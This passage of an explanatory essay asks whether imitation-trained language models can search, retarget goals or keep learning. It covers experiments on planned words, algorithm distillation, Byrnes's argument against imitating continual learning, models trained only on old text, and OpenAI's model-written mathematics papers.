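Another possible explanation is that the model relies on a conclusion that came from the deeper analysis but remains in the trace without it. A model may examine several replies and then write that the move looks strong. If that verdict mentions only the move itself, it counts as shallow analysis and stays when the deeper paragraphs are removed. The model can then read the verdict and make the same choice. To rule this out, the researchers could change a reply in the middle of the analysis, for example by adding an immediate win for the opponent, and let the model regenerate everything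 after it. A model that uses its look-ahead should then usually pick another move.

The models generate candidate moves and choose among them, which is at least a shallow search. For models that considered only a few moves, the list of candidates largely predicted the choice. Much of the selection had therefore happened before the models began comparing moves in writing, presumably through heuristics that suggested those moves.

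### Can researchers replace the target?

To find a retargetable search inside a language model, researchers would need to identify a component that represents the target and show that the search changes direction when they replace the component's contents. Accepting new goals in a prompt is not enough, since any language model does that.

The experiment on planned words in couplets comes closest to showing search. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the planned word with "green", the model wrote a new line that led to "green", so the planned word acts as a goal for the rest of the line, and that goal can be changed. But a model could write towards a word without having searched for it, and none of the experiments shows the model comparing several possible lines.

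The same study contains a second partial example. When the model was asked for the opposite of "small", the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and activated those for synonyms, and the model gave a synonym instead. This worked in English, French and Chinese, although the synonym features had to be about six times as active as usual. The intervention changed the goal from an opposite to a synonym without changing the word "small". However, the model probably retrieves a familiar synonym directly, which doesn't require generating and rejecting alternatives.

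The components that carry a plan also seem to be specific to the task. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that account for most of the effect of changing a rhyme but contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. Hanna and Ameisen likewise conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with the cases that are common or important in training, and do not use one circuit for every case. None of these studies has found a general search component whose target can be replaced.

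Number puzzles would allow a more direct test. While a model is working on 3, 5 and 7 with a target of 26, researchers could replace its internal representation of 26 with that of 38. A model with a retargetable search should then accept 35 + 3, which it would otherwise abandon. The number 26 would still be in the prompt, and the model might go back to it as Llama and Qwen go back to the rhyme word, so the researchers would have to intervene wherever the model reads the target. They would also have to check which calculations the model tries next, because the intervention could change the final comparison with the target without redirecting the search.

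## Copying a learner and getting a learner

Most of the demonstrators so far had finished learning before anyone copied them. Stockfish was as strong in the last position it scored as in the first, and A\* searched every maze in the same way. People, by contrast, change as they work. Someone who spends a month on number puzzles develops new methods, and a mathematician may need years to develop the concepts needed to solve a problem. A model trained on a record of such a person's work could copy the best solutions in it or learn how to improve.

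### Imitating whole training histories

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this with artificial learners in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They used reinforcement learning to train separate agents on many versions of a task and saved everything each agent did, from its first clumsy attempts to its last. They then trained a transformer to predict every action from the agent's observations, actions and rewards up to that point. This is next-token prediction with actions in place of words.

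The length of the history matters most. Each attempt at a task is an *episode*, after which the agent starts again. If the transformer sees several episodes at once, it has to predict actions that are slightly better than the ones it has just seen, because the original agent was improving. After training, the researchers fixed the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks, so only the record of its own recent attempts could change its behaviour.

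| Task | What the agent has to find |
|---|---|
| Bandit | The best of ten levers, in 100 tries |
| Dark Room | An invisible goal in a room of 9 by 9 squares |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door, in a room of the same size |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a three-dimensional maze, seen only as images |

The transformer improved with practice in all four environments. In the two dark rooms, it matched the final performance of RL², a method that uses reward to train a network to adapt to new tasks. In Watermaze, it came within 13% of RL². The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door positions in Dark Key-to-Door. A second transformer, trained only on the attempts of agents that had already mastered their tasks, mostly failed to improve.

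The transformer needed a context of two to four episodes to learn near-optimally. It also learned in fewer attempts than the agents it had copied, even in a test with a single agent at a time. For that test, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each history, so the transformer trained on histories that showed improvement at ten times the original speed. The original agents still ended up performing slightly better.

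### Going back to where the reward was

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a post on the LessWrong forum, offers a simpler explanation. The versions of Dark Room differ only in where the goal is, so one successful episode in the context reveals where the goal is. A short rule would be enough: if an earlier attempt ended in a reward, return to that spot, and otherwise wander. No square is more than eight moves from the centre of the room.

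The rule could also explain why the transformer trained on experts failed. Experts always reach the goal, so their records never show what to do after an attempt fails to earn a reward. The post speculates that this transformer picks a goal position it remembers from training and keeps returning to it.

The post does not examine the network, so it shows what would be enough to solve the task, not what the transformer learned. The rule is also a limited form of learning, since it lets an agent find a new goal without new training. But it has little in common with the algorithm that produced the histories, which adjusted a neural network's weights, and it would be useless for a different kind of task.

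The bandit is a better candidate for a copied learning algorithm. Its histories came from a method that, in a common version, always chooses the lever $a$ with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the lever's average reward so far, $n_a$ is how often the method has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of tries. After 100 tries, a lever with an average of 0.6 over 50 tries gets a value of about 1.03. A lever with an average of 0.2 over only five tries gets 1.56, so the method tries the neglected lever next.

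In training, the rewards were mostly under odd-numbered levers. When Laskin and colleagues moved them to even-numbered ones, the transformer still did nearly as well as the original method, so it had not just memorised which levers gave rewards. Everything the original method learns fits into ten averages and ten counts, which a transformer can recompute from the record. An agent that learns by changing a large network keeps what it has learned in thousands or millions of weights, which are much harder to reconstruct from its actions.

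### Byrnes's argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes turned this difficulty into a general argument in March 2026, in the LessWrong post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. His example is a transformer that watches a network learn the Atari game Breakout from scratch. The argument runs as follows:

- The Atari network improves by changing its weights over millions of steps, and later changes build on earlier ones.
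- The transformer learns to predict the network's moves. When this training ends, the transformer's own weights are fixed.
- From then on, the transformer has only its activations with which to reproduce what the changing weights did for the network.
- Training finds whichever transformer comes closest to the network's behaviour. We shouldn't expect its fixed weights to contain a second, quite different learning algorithm that they can run for millions of steps.
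- The only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running the learning algorithm itself.

Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed, because it could consider every possible program, including the learner's. He also accepts that activations can mimic a few updates. A language model could therefore imitate a man called Joe as he is today, and even Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that many texts explain. But Byrnes thinks it could not imitate the years in which Joe builds up a field that is missing from the training data.

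Byrnes thinks research on algorithm distillation confuses learning what a teacher found out with learning how to find things out. If you watch a friend take 20 tries to beat the final opponent in a video game and then do it yourself in two, you have learned how to beat that opponent, but you may be no better at working out how to beat another one.

He proposes a test that cuts off the training histories well before the teacher reaches its best performance. A transformer that has learned to learn should then do better than anything it saw in training. Laskin and colleagues showed that their transformer could start from mediocre attempts in its context and improve until it was nearly optimal. But their histories ran until the original agents had mastered their tasks, so the transformer had already seen excellent play in training.

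Commenters pointed Byrnes to later experiments. One thought a newer agent had outperformed its teacher, but withdrew the claim when it became clear that the published graph probably left out the later part of the teacher's training. Another system, OmniRL, trained on randomly generated tasks and then adapted to unfamiliar ones, which is a much bigger change than a new goal in the same room. According to the same commenter, it did not outperform agents trained with reward on those tasks. Someone else reported that a small recurrent network, trained to imitate the bandit method for 50 tries, kept learning successfully up to the hundredth try. This informal evidence suggests that a model can copy a simple learning rule well enough to keep using it beyond the length of its training examples.

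Much of Byrnes's argument applies to transformers however they were trained. One commenter observed that a transformer can carry out only about as many successive updates in one forward pass as it has layers, whether its weights came from imitation or from reward. Byrnes agrees that his conclusion also covers training by reward. If he is right, a model with fixed weights can't replace a learner whose weights change, even if the model is trained by reward instead of imitation.

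Imitation could still help produce a learner if the system can change its own weights. In another discussion, Byrnes agreed in principle that developers could write down a family of learning algorithms and use imitation to find the one that best matches a teacher. The copy would then keep learning, but only because its designers had given it a way to do so.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

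The Atari example leaves out a language model's ability to write notes, which Byrnes considers in a thought experiment. Developers train a model on text with no linear algebra and nothing derived from it. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks into its context and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A sentence about row operations and elementary matrices means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what a matrix is, and nobody can understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication. The model has to work all this out in one forward pass before it can write a useful first token. It has to start again for the second token, with the same weights and a textbook that is still unfamiliar.

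A student with the same textbook would be slow at first too, but after a few weeks the sentences would begin to make sense because her brain had changed. Byrnes adds that if the student could send her notes back to her earlier self, they wouldn't help much, because the earlier self would still have to spend weeks learning the subject.

The main reply is that a model can carry results forward in written notes that later passes can read. It could work out over many passes that a matrix represents a transformation of space, write this down in words that suit the model, and let later passes start from there. Transformers also store activations for everything in their context, and these could serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answers that the textbook already explains matrices this way, so the notes only make the textbook longer.

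Each side is right about a different kind of note. In the school maths experiments of Puduppully and colleagues, models solved problems with 15 dependent operations as long as the written intermediate results were correct. A note that reads "35" saves the next pass a multiplication because the model can already use numbers, but a note that reads "the rank is 2" helps only if the model can work out what follows from a matrix having rank 2. We don't yet know whether a model can write explanations that make up for a lack of that ability, and nobody has measured how many new concepts a context can introduce before the model can no longer use them correctly.

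Another reply is that reward on long tasks could select for the missing skills. If a model is rewarded only after hours of work, it would help to write explanations it can use later, notice when one isn't working and look for another. The commenter who made this reply concedes that current models are bad at this and that such training would be inefficient. If the training worked, the ability to learn in context would also come partly from reward.

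### Models trained only on old text

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, but experiments with models trained only on old text come fairly close. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, when nobody had yet built a programmable digital computer. They showed models of this kind a few short Python programs, then gave them 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test.

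The models solved far fewer problems than models of the same size trained on web pages, though they slowly improved as they got larger. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f". The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

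Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but a heuristic such as "to undo something, swap plus and minus" would also have worked. A better test would use a code that numbers the letters from 0 to 25, multiplies each number by 5 and keeps the remainder after division by 26. Letter 7 then becomes 9. Dividing 9 by 5 doesn't give 7 back, so the decoder has to multiply by 21 and take the remainder again.

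The limited success is what Byrnes would expect, but it is weak evidence for his view. The models are small by current standards, and their training text came from scanned pages full of errors. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A handful of programs also helps much less than a textbook. Linear algebra is older than 1931, but researchers could instead give such a model Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and ask it to design a machine that the paper doesn't describe. They could test Byrnes's argument and the main reply together by comparing three models: one that may write notes, one that may not, and one whose weights are updated on the paper.

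Any such test depends on keeping later text out of the training data. The 13-billion-parameter model can produce some details about the Second World War and the United Nations, presumably because some documents were misdated or had modern introductions. Asking a current model to pretend that it is 1930 is no substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge. To detect leaks, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, and a correct answer about an earlier event could also come from a modern account.

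Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A project called GPT-1900 has tried something similar on a small scale, but it can't show whether imitation alone would be enough. According to the model description *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its developers also rewarded the model for reasoning about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect. The project's standard base model had also seen some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which presents a version trained without it. The chat version of Levine and colleagues' model has a similar problem. Modern Claude models judged its answers during training, so only the base model is suitable for testing imitation.

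### Sutton and Karpathy on what is missing

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wants AI systems to learn from their own experience of the world, as animals do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to this view in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as saying that developers are building "ghosts or spirits", not animals, because they train models "by imitation of humans" and not by evolution.

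The blogger thezvi paraphrases the rest of the exchange in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Patel, drawing on Sutton, said that evolution gives an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. On that view, text supplies what people have found but not their way of finding more. Karpathy answered that evolution prepares animals, so they don't learn from nothing, and that they use reward mostly for things like motor skills. He regards imitating text as a crude way to get a useful starting point that developers know how to build.

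Karpathy also sees large gaps between how models and people learn. Current models don't retain what someone tells them, and they have nothing like sleep, which he thinks helps people turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge. A person who reads a book thinks about it and discusses it with friends, while a model only learns to predict the next word. Having a model write its own reflections doesn't easily solve this, because ten reflections on the same chapter turn out nearly identical, and training on them makes the model worse. He also criticizes training with reward, because it strengthens everything in a successful attempt, regardless of whether each step was good.

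Sutton and Karpathy agree that imitating text does not produce a system that keeps learning. Sutton would start with learning from experience, whereas Karpathy would start with imitation and gradually make the result more like an animal. Karpathy's experience writing nanochat, an unusual program, fits Byrnes's account. Coding models kept misreading the program because they had memorized the typical ways of doing things. But this was one person's experience with models from 2025, and it doesn't establish whether the models lacked an ability to learn or gave too much weight to familiar code.

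### New theorems as evidence

If models now discover new mathematics, they must be doing more than repeating what people wrote. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture, two famous subjects in pure mathematics. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them.

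A Lean proof is strong evidence that a formal statement is true. People still have to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims, and that nobody had proved it before. Results that pass both checks can't be copies of finished proofs in the training data, so they would be strong evidence against the idea that models only store the products of human reasoning.

Correct theorems from a language model would not show that the model learned anything while it worked. Stockfish finds moves that nobody has played before, and its program is the same afterwards. Byrnes's claim concerns new concepts that a learner then uses to build further ones, and he wrote in March 2026 that language models had not yet supplied useful new ways of thinking about mathematics. A long list of correct theorems could be consistent with his claim if the proofs combine existing ideas. A clearer counterexample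 would be a concept that the model introduced in one manuscript and then had to use in many later ones.

Like the Olympiad scores, the results cannot isolate the contribution of imitation. OpenAI also trains its leading models with reward, and a program such as Lean can give a model feedback on which of its attempts failed, during training or while it works on a problem. Byrnes raised this point about an earlier system that relied on Lean, noting that people did mathematics for a very long time without any such checker. To measure what imitation contributes, a developer would have to test the model before and after reward training on the same open problems, with the same number of attempts and the same checker. The earlier version would also have to be trained on text containing no solutions written by reward-trained models.
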